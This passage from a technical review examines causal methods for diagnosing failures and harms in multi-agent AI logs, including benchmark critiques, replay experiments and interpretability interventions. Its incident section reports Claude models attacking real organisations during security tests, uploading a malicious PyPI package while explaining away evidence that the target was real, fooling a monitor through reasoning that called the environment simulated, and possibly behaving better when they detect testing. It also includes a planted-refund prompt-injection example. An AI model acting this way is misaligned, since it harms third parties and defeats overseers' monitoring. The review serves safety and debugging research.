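| All-at-Once | 54.3 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 5.3 |
| Step-by-Step | 35.2 / 34.5 | 25.5 / 7.0 |
| Binary Search | 44.1 / 51.7 | 24.0 / 6.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 / 56.8 | 36.2 / 18.2 |

Ma and colleagues' system seems to have a large lead in finding the step. But All-at-Once names the right agent more often in the algorithm-generated runs, contrary to their claim that the system beats every baseline on every measure.

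It is also unclear whether the comparison is fair. Ma and colleagues set aside 10% of the benchmark's 184 runs for testing, which is about 18 runs, perhaps six of them hand-crafted. The baselines' agent scores on the hand-crafted runs match whole numbers of runs out of 58 (55.2% is 32 out of 58), so they probably cover all the hand-crafted runs. If the new system's scores cover only the held-out runs, its lead over Step-by-Step on the hand-crafted ones is less than one run. If they cover all 184, the system was trained on most of the runs it was tested on. Ma and colleagues averaged five repetitions and report statistically significant improvements, but repeating a test on the same few runs doesn't add new cases.

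### Whether the log can support the tests

Every run in Who&When failed, so the outcome never varies. A constant is independent of every other variable, so no CI test on these logs can link a step to failure as opposed to success. CDC-MAS must therefore use a different outcome, perhaps a quality score for each step or the human labels in the training runs. If it uses the labels, it learns to predict which steps people would call decisive. This could help with debugging, but it doesn't show what caused the failure.

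Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* how someone who reads only failed runs could easily mistake a common problem for the cause. Their example comes from MAST, a well-known catalogue of agent failures. MAST lists poor verification as one type of failure, but its developers found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

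A single run also contains too little data. Nine steps give only eight pairs of successive steps, so in a standard test that holds one other signal fixed, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The context vector also seems to describe the run as a whole. If so, it has the same value at every step, and holding it fixed within one run does not affect the result.

Pooling runs would provide more data and let the context vary, but each column would have to mean the same thing in every run. The third step might be a web search in one system and a piece of code in another. Features such as difficulty and timing do carry over, and a graph of those might show that hard steps tend to precede inconsistent text. Showing that step 16 caused a particular failure would still require knowing what would have happened in that run with a different step 16. The paper's main text doesn't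 specify the pooled runs, the conditional independence test or the test's threshold.

### What the ablation isolates

Ma and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs:

| Removed component | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| context vector | 40.7 | 22.3 |
| Shapley values | 42.1 | 24.5 |
| reversal of data-flow arrows | 40.7 | 28.1 |
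| simulated corrections | 45.6 | 30.4 |

Removing the context vector lowers the score by 13.9 points, to below that of the Step-by-Step prompt. This result comes closest to showing that the CI tests matter, but the vector also helps orient the links and weight the final ranking, so the drop could come from any of these three uses. Keeping the vector and dropping the tests, for example by linking every step to all later ones, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

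The system uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to look for the agent. But removing them also lowers step accuracy by 11.7 points, nearly as much as removing the context vector does. Step accuracy therefore depends heavily on components unrelated to independence tests.

### Whether a learned vector can replace hidden causes

Ma and colleagues prove that, given enough data, CDC-MAS finds the true graph under the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency". This last assumption presumably means that no hidden common causes remain once the context vector is known. It takes the place of causal sufficiency, which Averin and colleagues list among the assumptions for PC.

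The vector may not fully account for hidden causes, because the transformer has only recorded information to work with. Ma and colleagues give fluctuations in outside services as an example of a hidden cause, but the transformer can capture an outage only to the extent that the outage leaves traces in the log.

Suppose two steps call the same outside service, which is down during a fifth of runs. Each step fails 60% of the time when the service is down and 10% of the time otherwise, and neither step affects the other. Even if the context vector identified outages correctly 90% of the time, the steps' failures would still be correlated after conditioning on it. Among the runs it marked as outages, the second step would fail in 57% of those where the first had failed and 35% of the rest. With enough runs, a CI test would wrongly indicate a causal link between the steps.

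Conditioning on the vector can also create a spurious link between two steps. The vector includes information about how the run unfolded. If that covers something like the total number of retries, which both steps can increase, the vector is partly a collider. A richer vector captures more hidden causes, but probably also more consequences of the steps.

### The reversed arrows

Ma and colleagues also propose a "performance causal inversion principle". They draw an arrow from each step to the steps that use its output, then reverse every arrow and call the result a causal graph.

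Their example contradicts this. One agent collects data and another analyses it. If the first provides incomplete data, the analysis fails, and Ma and colleagues write that the first agent's performance is the root cause of the second's. Causation therefore runs in the same direction as the data, from collection to analysis. The reversed graph has an arrow from analysis to collection, which implies that repairing the analysis would improve data already collected. In the invented log, the principle would turn R → M → H into H → M → R.

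Reversed arrows make sense as directions for a search, because an investigator who starts from the wrong answer has to work backwards. This may be why removing the reversal lowers both scores by about 8 points. But the formulas that follow treat the arrows as causal. They make each agent's performance depend on the quality of the input from its "parents" in the graph, which after the reversal are the agents that receive its output.

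### The repair experiment

The best evidence for the system comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on human labels. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o use the system's diagnosis to rewrite the faulty step in 50 failed runs, then restarted each run from that step. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, while a random change raised it only to 18.3%.

The diagnoses were useful, but the experiment can't show whether the causal graph made them so, because it had no group in which GPT-4o repaired the run after an ordinary prompt such as Step-by-Step. In one of the paper's examples, the repair changes "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films". A language model could probably suggest that change without any independence tests.

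### Reading the graph from the log, or having a model draw it

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds its graph from recorded dependencies, without conditional independence tests. The graph links consecutive actions by the same agent, the sending of a message to its receipt, and a step that produces a value to the steps that use it. The program follows these links backwards from the visible error and ranks the steps it reaches.

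On 550 synthetic failures, AgentTrace ranked the planted bug first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. However, features describing a step's position reached 87.3% by themselves, and Wang had planted 60% of the bugs in steps 2 and 3 of runs with 8 to 15 steps. AgentTrace does more than pick early steps, since it also found 92.7% of the late bugs, and two of its four position features are calculated from the graph. But the runs were generated from templates, so they are likely to be more regular than real ones.

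In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present CHIEF, which uses a language model to draw the graph. The model divides a run into subtasks, summarises each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and links the parts. It then writes success criteria for each subtask, works backwards through the subtasks that fail them, and reasons about which error led to the failure. DCFA works similarly but has stricter rules for links. It accepts a link from one step to a later one only if a language model judges that the later step wouldn't have occurred without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model makes these judgements without actually changing any steps, and DCFA's developers call the result "causal-inspired".

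DeFA combines the two approaches. A language model works out the system's conventions, such as how a tool request pairs with its result, and an ordinary program uses those conventions to link steps. The language model then adds links wherever a later step uses content from an earlier one.

The table shows how often each method found the right step. For methods scored separately on the two subsets, the last column is the weighted average of the two scores.

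| Method | Where the graph comes from | Algorithm-generated (%) | Hand-crafted (%) | All runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no graph | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| CDC-MAS | CI tests | 36.2 | 18.2 | 30.5 |
| CHIEF | language model | 52.0 | 29.3 | 44.8 |
| DCFA (with DeepSeek-R1) | language model | 53.2 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| DeFA (with GLM-5.2) | conventions and language model | – | – | 52.7 |

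The newer methods also use newer models, so these scores don't show that graphs drawn by language models are better than graphs from CI tests. In the DCFA experiments, the plain Step-by-Step prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.1% and 15.5% on the two subsets, close to the scores of CDC-MAS. Deng and colleagues got 37.5% on all 184 runs using Binary Search with Qwen3.8-Max. CDC-MAS might also improve with a newer model, but nobody seems to have tried.

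CHIEF's ablation shows more clearly what a graph contributes. Adding only the graph, with the same language model, raised step accuracy from 13.5% to 24.6% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 5.2% to 19.0% on the hand-crafted ones. But it lowered agent accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 50.0% to 37.9%, perhaps because the model had trouble using so much extra structure. The developers also warn that the model can invent links, and that these errors carry over into the diagnosis.

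*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to this whole approach. It argues that language models can help prepare data and explain results but shouldn't supply causal links or their directions, because it is hard to tell whether these come from the data or from associations in text. That seems right if the aim is a causal graph, but an unreliable graph may still be useful to an engineer who only needs a good place to start debugging.

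### High scores without any causal reasoning

Some methods do well without a graph. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear model to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them. On 126 runs from Who&When, apparently the algorithm-generated subset, the model's top-ranked step was correct 37.5% of the time, slightly more often than CDC-MAS's. In *CatchBench* (2026), also on 126 runs, a leading language model used as a judge scored highest, although the scores of eight judges were too close to separate.

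RecordRoute did far better on *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark with 12,326 failures. The benchmark creates failures by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. RecordRoute found 90.9% of the injected errors in the text runs but 27.1% of those in a separate set of natural failures. The two sets involve different agent systems, so injection may not explain the whole gap.

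Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that language models trained to find the errors injected into agent logs probably owe much of their accuracy to a pattern in where the agent's written reasoning stops. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the reasoning stops at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is almost always right. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

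The same problem could affect a test of PC on an AI service's log. If researchers planted contaminated documents that were easy to recognise, any method that detected the pattern would score highly, even if it could not find the cause of a natural failure.

People can also disagree about what caused a natural failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance on Who&When to the benchmark's assumption that each failure has one correct cause. In AgentTrace's synthetic runs, 12 of the 28 misses involved several plausible root causes, even though Wang had planted only one bug in each run.

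### What is left for independence tests to discover

When a log records which step read which output, much of the causal graph is already known. If no information could have passed from one step to another, directly or through other steps, the first can't have caused the second to go wrong. Conditional independence tests aren't needed to rule out such causes, and with few runs they would be worse at it.

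A graph of the inputs each agent step received shows only what could have affected that step. Many agents read the entire conversation before every step, so the graph links each step to all later ones and gives the investigator little more than the order of events. An agent may also read a document and ignore it. Conditional independence tests could in principle find out which of the possible links matter, given many comparable runs.

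A service with a fixed sequence of steps could supply suitable data for conditional independence tests. Suppose every request goes through a retriever, a planner, a tool call and a reviewer, and the log includes successes as well as failures. Each role has its own column, which means the same thing in every request. An operator could test whether the quality of the retrieved documents still predicts failure once the quality of the plan is fixed. If it doesn't, and the usual assumptions hold, the documents affect failure only through the plan. The record of which steps feed into which would rule out impossible causal links and so reduce the number of tests.

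Even then, the wiring covers only what happens inside the system, so hidden common causes such as a user's intentions could create false links. The result would also be about the failure rate, whereas the methods above are meant to explain one failed run.

### Harmful outputs as the outcome

Who&When and similar benchmarks label task failure, which differs from harm. An agent that miscounts films has failed without hurting anyone. A collection of failures would also leave out a run in which an agent completed its task but followed planted instructions to email a customer's data to an attacker.

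The task failures in Who&When are also easier to study than rare harms with unreliable labels, because the tasks have known answers and multi-agent systems often fail them.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run PC, PCMCI, FCI or a similar method on AI logs with harmful outputs as the outcome, though companies may have done so privately. The closest published work is Pakhomov and Nijkamp's analysis of ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. They used ordinary regression to study how malicious content reaches an agent when it leads to unsafe actions.

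Among the 9,199 runs in which the attack succeeded, 84.9% had received the attack content in a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, because its designers used that route in 84.6% of the task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and similar routes, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect in either direction.

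This interval is wide for 24,000 runs, probably because there are about 80 runs for each pair of tasks, and runs of the same task resemble one another. A conditional independence test that treated all 24,000 runs as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. Missing records might also have produced even a clear difference between the routes, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify when the agent first encountered the malicious content in 97% of the runs with service responses but only 69% of the rest.

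Researchers could test PC directly with a similar set-up. They could run one agent system many times, choose at random which runs receive a contaminated document, and label the outputs by hand. They would then know whether contamination causes harm, and could check whether PC gives the same answer on logs where the contamination wasn't assigned at random. To explain a single unsafe action, Pakhomov and Nijkamp instead recommend restoring the agent to a saved state, changing only the suspected part of its history and letting it continue.

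## Experiments that change the system instead of reading its logs

An operator can often restart an AI system from a saved point, change one factor and see what happens. Such an experiment doesn't require causal sufficiency, because no hidden cause can influence a factor that the operator sets. It doesn't require faithfulness either, because it measures an effect directly instead of inferring it from a pattern of independences.

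### Replaying a single run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. The tool restores the state just before a step, has the same model choose its action again, and lets the run finish. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of outcomes. If many of the new runs avoid the original's bad outcome, the choice made at that step mattered.

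In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action in the log is the refund call, but it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. The order lookup therefore seems to matter, because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund. To address this, Shah picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, and calls that step the *point of commitment*.

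For rare harms, this rule can give a trivial answer. Suppose a harmful output in the invented log followed a contaminated document and a compliant state. If the operator redraws only the output, 95% of the reruns are harmless, so the point of commitment is the output itself. Replacing the document, which the tool also allows, is more useful. Harm would occur in 4.0% of reruns with the original document and 0.7% with a clean one. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 320 reruns with each document.

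Even then, the operator learns only how likely harm was for this request. Each rerun draws new random numbers, so it can't show whether a clean document would have prevented this particular output. Reusing the original draws would help, but Shah notes that this is hard once the runs contain different text.

When a failure requires two mistakes, measuring each step separately can overstate their combined effect. In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and the published figures imply that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, which leaves 9% of outcomes bad, a reduction of 91 percentage points. Redrawing only the later step gives a reduction of 70 points. The two reductions add up to 161 points, but the steps together account for only 91.

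Shapley values divide the credit among steps without counting any of it twice. A step's value is the average increase in the share of bad outcomes when that step is held at its original, bad value, taken over every order in which the steps could be held. Holding either of the two steps first raises the share from 9% to 30%, and holding it second raises the share from 30% to 100%, so each step's value is the average of 21 and 70, or 45.5 percentage points. The tool's estimates were 44 and 45, with about zero for a step that had no effect.

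In another test, the tool correctly found the decisive step among three. These tests used artificial systems built to have a known answer, so they show that the calculations work, but not how well the tool does on real agents. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, because a replay that sent real emails or payments could do harm. The number of reruns is another obstacle. For a run of 50 steps, 20 orderings with 20 reruns at each stage would take about 20,000 reruns.

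### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind CDC-MAS) describes a system that uses reruns to test diagnoses a language model has made from a log. The system splits a failed multi-agent run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, the language model identifies the step that went wrong and writes a correction to the plan or to an agent's instructions. The system then restores the run to that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

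A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns but got little or no further than before. If they got further without succeeding, the diagnosis is partly confirmed. Most other cases are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the correction. These are the results on two collections of tasks that require searching for information:

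| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In total, the reruns confirmed 49 diagnoses and refuted 46, so a plausible reading of the log was wrong about as often as it was right. In one refuted case, the language model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open it again didn't change the result.

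Many cases were inconclusive because the agents lacked abilities they needed. For example, one correction required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

A confirmed diagnosis can still be wrong, because a rerun can succeed by luck. If unedited reruns succeeded 20% of the time, about 10% of diagnoses would pass the two-out-of-three test even if the corrections did nothing. DoVer beat two methods that let the system criticise its own final answer, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed runs. But those methods start from the end of the run, so they don't show how often an unedited rerun would succeed from the point where DoVer makes its correction. A correction can also help without addressing the original error, and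 Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could repair the same run.

The logs published with Who&When contained only the agents' messages, which wasn't enough to restart a run, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and save the system's state at every step. An operator who wants to replay incidents has to start saving those states before the incidents happen.

### Changing what happens inside the model

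Researchers who have a model's weights can also intervene on its parts. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given component. They start with pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They run the model on both prompts, then run the harmful one again with one component's activations replaced by those from the harmless run. The indirect effect of component M is

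IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P*_harmful(M) − P_harmless|

Each P is the set of probabilities for the next token, P* is that set after the replacement, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens.

Suppose the model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time for the harmless prompt and 20% of the time for the harmful one, and otherwise with "Sorry". The distance between the two distributions is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If a replacement raises the 20% to 50%, the distance falls to 0.8, so the indirect effect is 0.6. If it lowers the 20% to 10%, the distance grows to 1.6, so the indirect effect is −0.2.

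Ganguli and Moraffah tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The indirect effect was about zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. The late-layer effect came mainly from the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and hardly at all from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They conclude that harmful content arises in the late MLP blocks and that the final layer acts as a gate.

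The measurements don't clearly support that conclusion. A positive effect means the next token became more like the harmless one. This could happen because the model stopped refusing or just because the topic changed. In the bomb-and-book example, replacing one late layer changed the likeliest next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word would begin a refusal or a tutorial.

The near-zero and negative effects for whole layers are also puzzling. Each layer of these models works only on what the previous layer passes to it, so replacing everything a layer passes on should reproduce the harmless run exactly and give the largest possible effect at every layer. The reported effects suggest that the replacement was partial or that the words in the two prompts didn't line up.

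Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, use a different kind of intervention and locate the safety mechanisms in different layers. They switch off individual neurons or blank out words, then have a judge decide whether the whole answer is harmful. They find the mechanisms in layers 2 to 12, with only 1–2% of neurons playing a critical role. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The early layers may recognise a harmful request while the late ones shape the reply, but neither study tests this.

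Interventions can also show that a signal predicts an outcome without causing it. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct encode the entropy of its next-token probabilities. They sorted activations into 20 groups by this entropy, averaged each group, and pushed the model's activations towards each average. If the signal controlled the entropy, pushing towards an average with 0.5 nats more entropy should raise the actual entropy by about 0.5 nats, a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.011 on chat text and 0.035 on web text.

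Steering another signal, which tracks how surprising the latest word was, did change the entropy by roughly the expected amount. So steering can work in this model, although the two tests used different layers and strengths.

A log column for the entropy signal would predict the output's entropy very well. PC would probably keep the link between them, and time order would turn it into an arrow from the signal to the output. Similarly, an activation probe for harmful intent might work well as an alarm even if suppressing the signal it reads prevented no harm.

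### Randomising live traffic

Operators can also experiment on live traffic. Suppose a random number generator assigns 1% of requests to a stricter filter setting. Attack pressure and user intent can't influence the assignment, so any difference in harm beyond chance is an effect of the setting. Such an experiment can reveal an effect even when strictness and harm have almost no correlation in the ordinary log, as in the simulated controller.

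The operator has to randomly assign the filter setting by request or by user, not by day. If the filter were stricter on randomly chosen days, the harm rate would fall and an adaptive controller would loosen the filter again. Changing the setting for only 1% of requests barely changes the overall rate. The operator should also exclude those requests from the harm rate the controller uses, and prevent the controller from adjusting their setting.

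A company could also route users at random, giving each of three updates to a separately chosen random half of them. It could then estimate the effect of each update even if all three went out in the same week, which would have helped with the overlapping changes to Claude Code.

The rarer the harm, the more requests are needed. The table gives the sample needed to detect the effect 80% of the time if the stricter setting halves the harm rate, labels are perfect, and requests are independent. The service is assumed to handle a million requests a day, with 1% of them getting the stricter setting.

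| Normal harm rate | Requests at the stricter setting | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 4 hours |
| 35.2 in 100,000 | 46,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.2 million | 11 months |

Testing a stricter setting mainly causes some unnecessary refusals, while testing a looser one exposes people to harm. To detect a setting that doubles the harm rate, the operator would have to allow about 16 additional harmful outputs, almost regardless of how rare the harm is. That may be acceptable if the outputs are calculator tricks, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

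A safer alternative is to record what a looser filter would have let through while the real filter keeps blocking it. This shows which texts would have reached users, but not what users would have done next. Deliberately giving real users contaminated documents would be hard to justify, so this experiment should be run in a replay.

Results from a small experiment can also fail to hold in a full rollout. Attackers have little reason to adapt to a filter that affects 1% of requests, but they may find a way around it once it affects everyone. If settings vary by request, an attacker can keep retrying until one request gets a looser filter. Assigning settings by account makes this harder, but requests from the same account resemble each other, so the experiment needs more requests.

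### Four incidents in security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

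Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the three incidents known at the time closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this to be what the models believed. Anthropic revised that account in September, partly because of experiments in which it edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points.

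Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that the server was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated route instead.

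Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In unedited reruns, it accessed or attacked the company's site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real, in the form of a record showing a long-established business, made almost no difference (67%). Evidence about permission reduced the rate to 23% when it was a banner forbidding access, and to zero when it was a note from the operator.

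The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When researchers reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. The name therefore mattered, but the original stop was mostly luck, even though the log alone makes it look like a safeguard that worked. In another experiment, researchers restarted the model after its assigned target had gone offline and gave it a way to quit without penalty. It quit within four turns every time.

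The reruns help explain individual actions, but not why Mythos 5 was so prone to explaining away evidence. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Anthropic also took an intermediate version of the model and continued training it with more exercises that reward respecting limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. If only one model was trained each way, some of the difference could be due to chance.

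### Whether the misconfiguration would have shown up in a log

Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about the open connection until they reviewed the transcripts. A column for the intended setting would have read "no internet" in every run, and one for the actual setting would have read "internet" in every run of a misconfigured environment. Like the outcome in Who&When, neither column would have varied across those runs, so no CI test on them could have linked either one to harm.

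The signal would have varied only if the log had recorded actual connections and included both these runs and properly isolated ones. Anthropic later reconstructed something similar by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. But Anthropic had started looking because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed one of the four incidents.

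We can tell without statistics that a model can't break into a system it can't reach. It is harder to explain why some runs with access led to harm and others didn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. All 43 had the same access, so access can't explain why the model took these actions in some runs and not others.

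The harm column could have been wrong as well. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning included the claim that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A log labelled by that monitor would probably have recorded the most serious of the four incidents as harmless.

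### Where reruns mislead

A rerun can differ from live use in ways that affect the result. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested.

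Editing a transcript also changes more than the suspected factor. G. and Lindsey found that models are much less certain when they continue text they didn't write, so an inserted passage puts a model in an unusual state whatever its content. In Anthropic's reruns of the internal research model, inserting a neutral statement into its reasoning raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. An experiment therefore needs a control group with a neutral edit as well as one with no edit.

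The point where a replay starts also matters. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A replay that starts late in a run may mostly measure the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing.

Repeating long runs takes a lot of model time. For a 10-hour run, 320 reruns with each of two documents would take 6,400 hours. Replaying ordinary traffic is impractical for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 200,000 runs, 100,000 reruns would produce half a case on average. Starting from sessions that ended in harm is much more efficient, but the results apply only to the kinds of harm that somebody detected.

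### Using the log to choose the experiments

Logs and experiments can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A log covers all the traffic but leaves many explanations open, while an experiment can settle one question at a time. An operator could combine them as follows:

1. Save what a replay needs, including the exact model version, prompts, documents, tool results and system state, for a random sample of sessions as well as the flagged ones.
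2. When harm rises, compare the periods before and after, and use independence tests to draw up a short list of suspects. Keep the links that FCI leaves undecided.
3. Add suspects that the log can't reveal, such as settings that never vary. Check these directly, for instance by trying to open an internet connection from inside the test environment.
4. Replay harmful sessions with one suspect changed, alongside reruns with a neutral edit and with none.
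5. Try the most promising fix on a random share of live traffic, and have people check the harm labels.

InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a tool that finds recurring failures in production sessions and looks for their causes in the deployed source code. After developers changed an agent's prompt, they replayed 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 of them, down from 15, and omitted dietary preferences in none, down from 7. Most harms are rarer than these failures and can't be tested with only 32 sessions.

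In the invented system, FCI left open whether contaminated documents cause harm or whether a hidden attack campaign causes both. The operator can settle this by rerunning each of the 404 harmful sessions that had a contaminated document, ten times with that document and ten times with a clean one. If the documents cause the harm, about 163 of the 4,040 reruns with contaminated documents should end in harm, but only about 27 of the 4,040 with clean ones. If the attackers' prompts cause it, harm should be equally common in both groups, because the reruns keep the prompts.

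If the documents turn out to be the cause, the operator can remove their source for a random half of live requests, which puts nobody at extra risk. The harm rate in that half should fall from 1.0% to 0.7%, and detecting the drop would take about 12,000 requests in each half. If the rate falls by less, the attackers may have found another way to cause harm, and the operator can look for it in the log.
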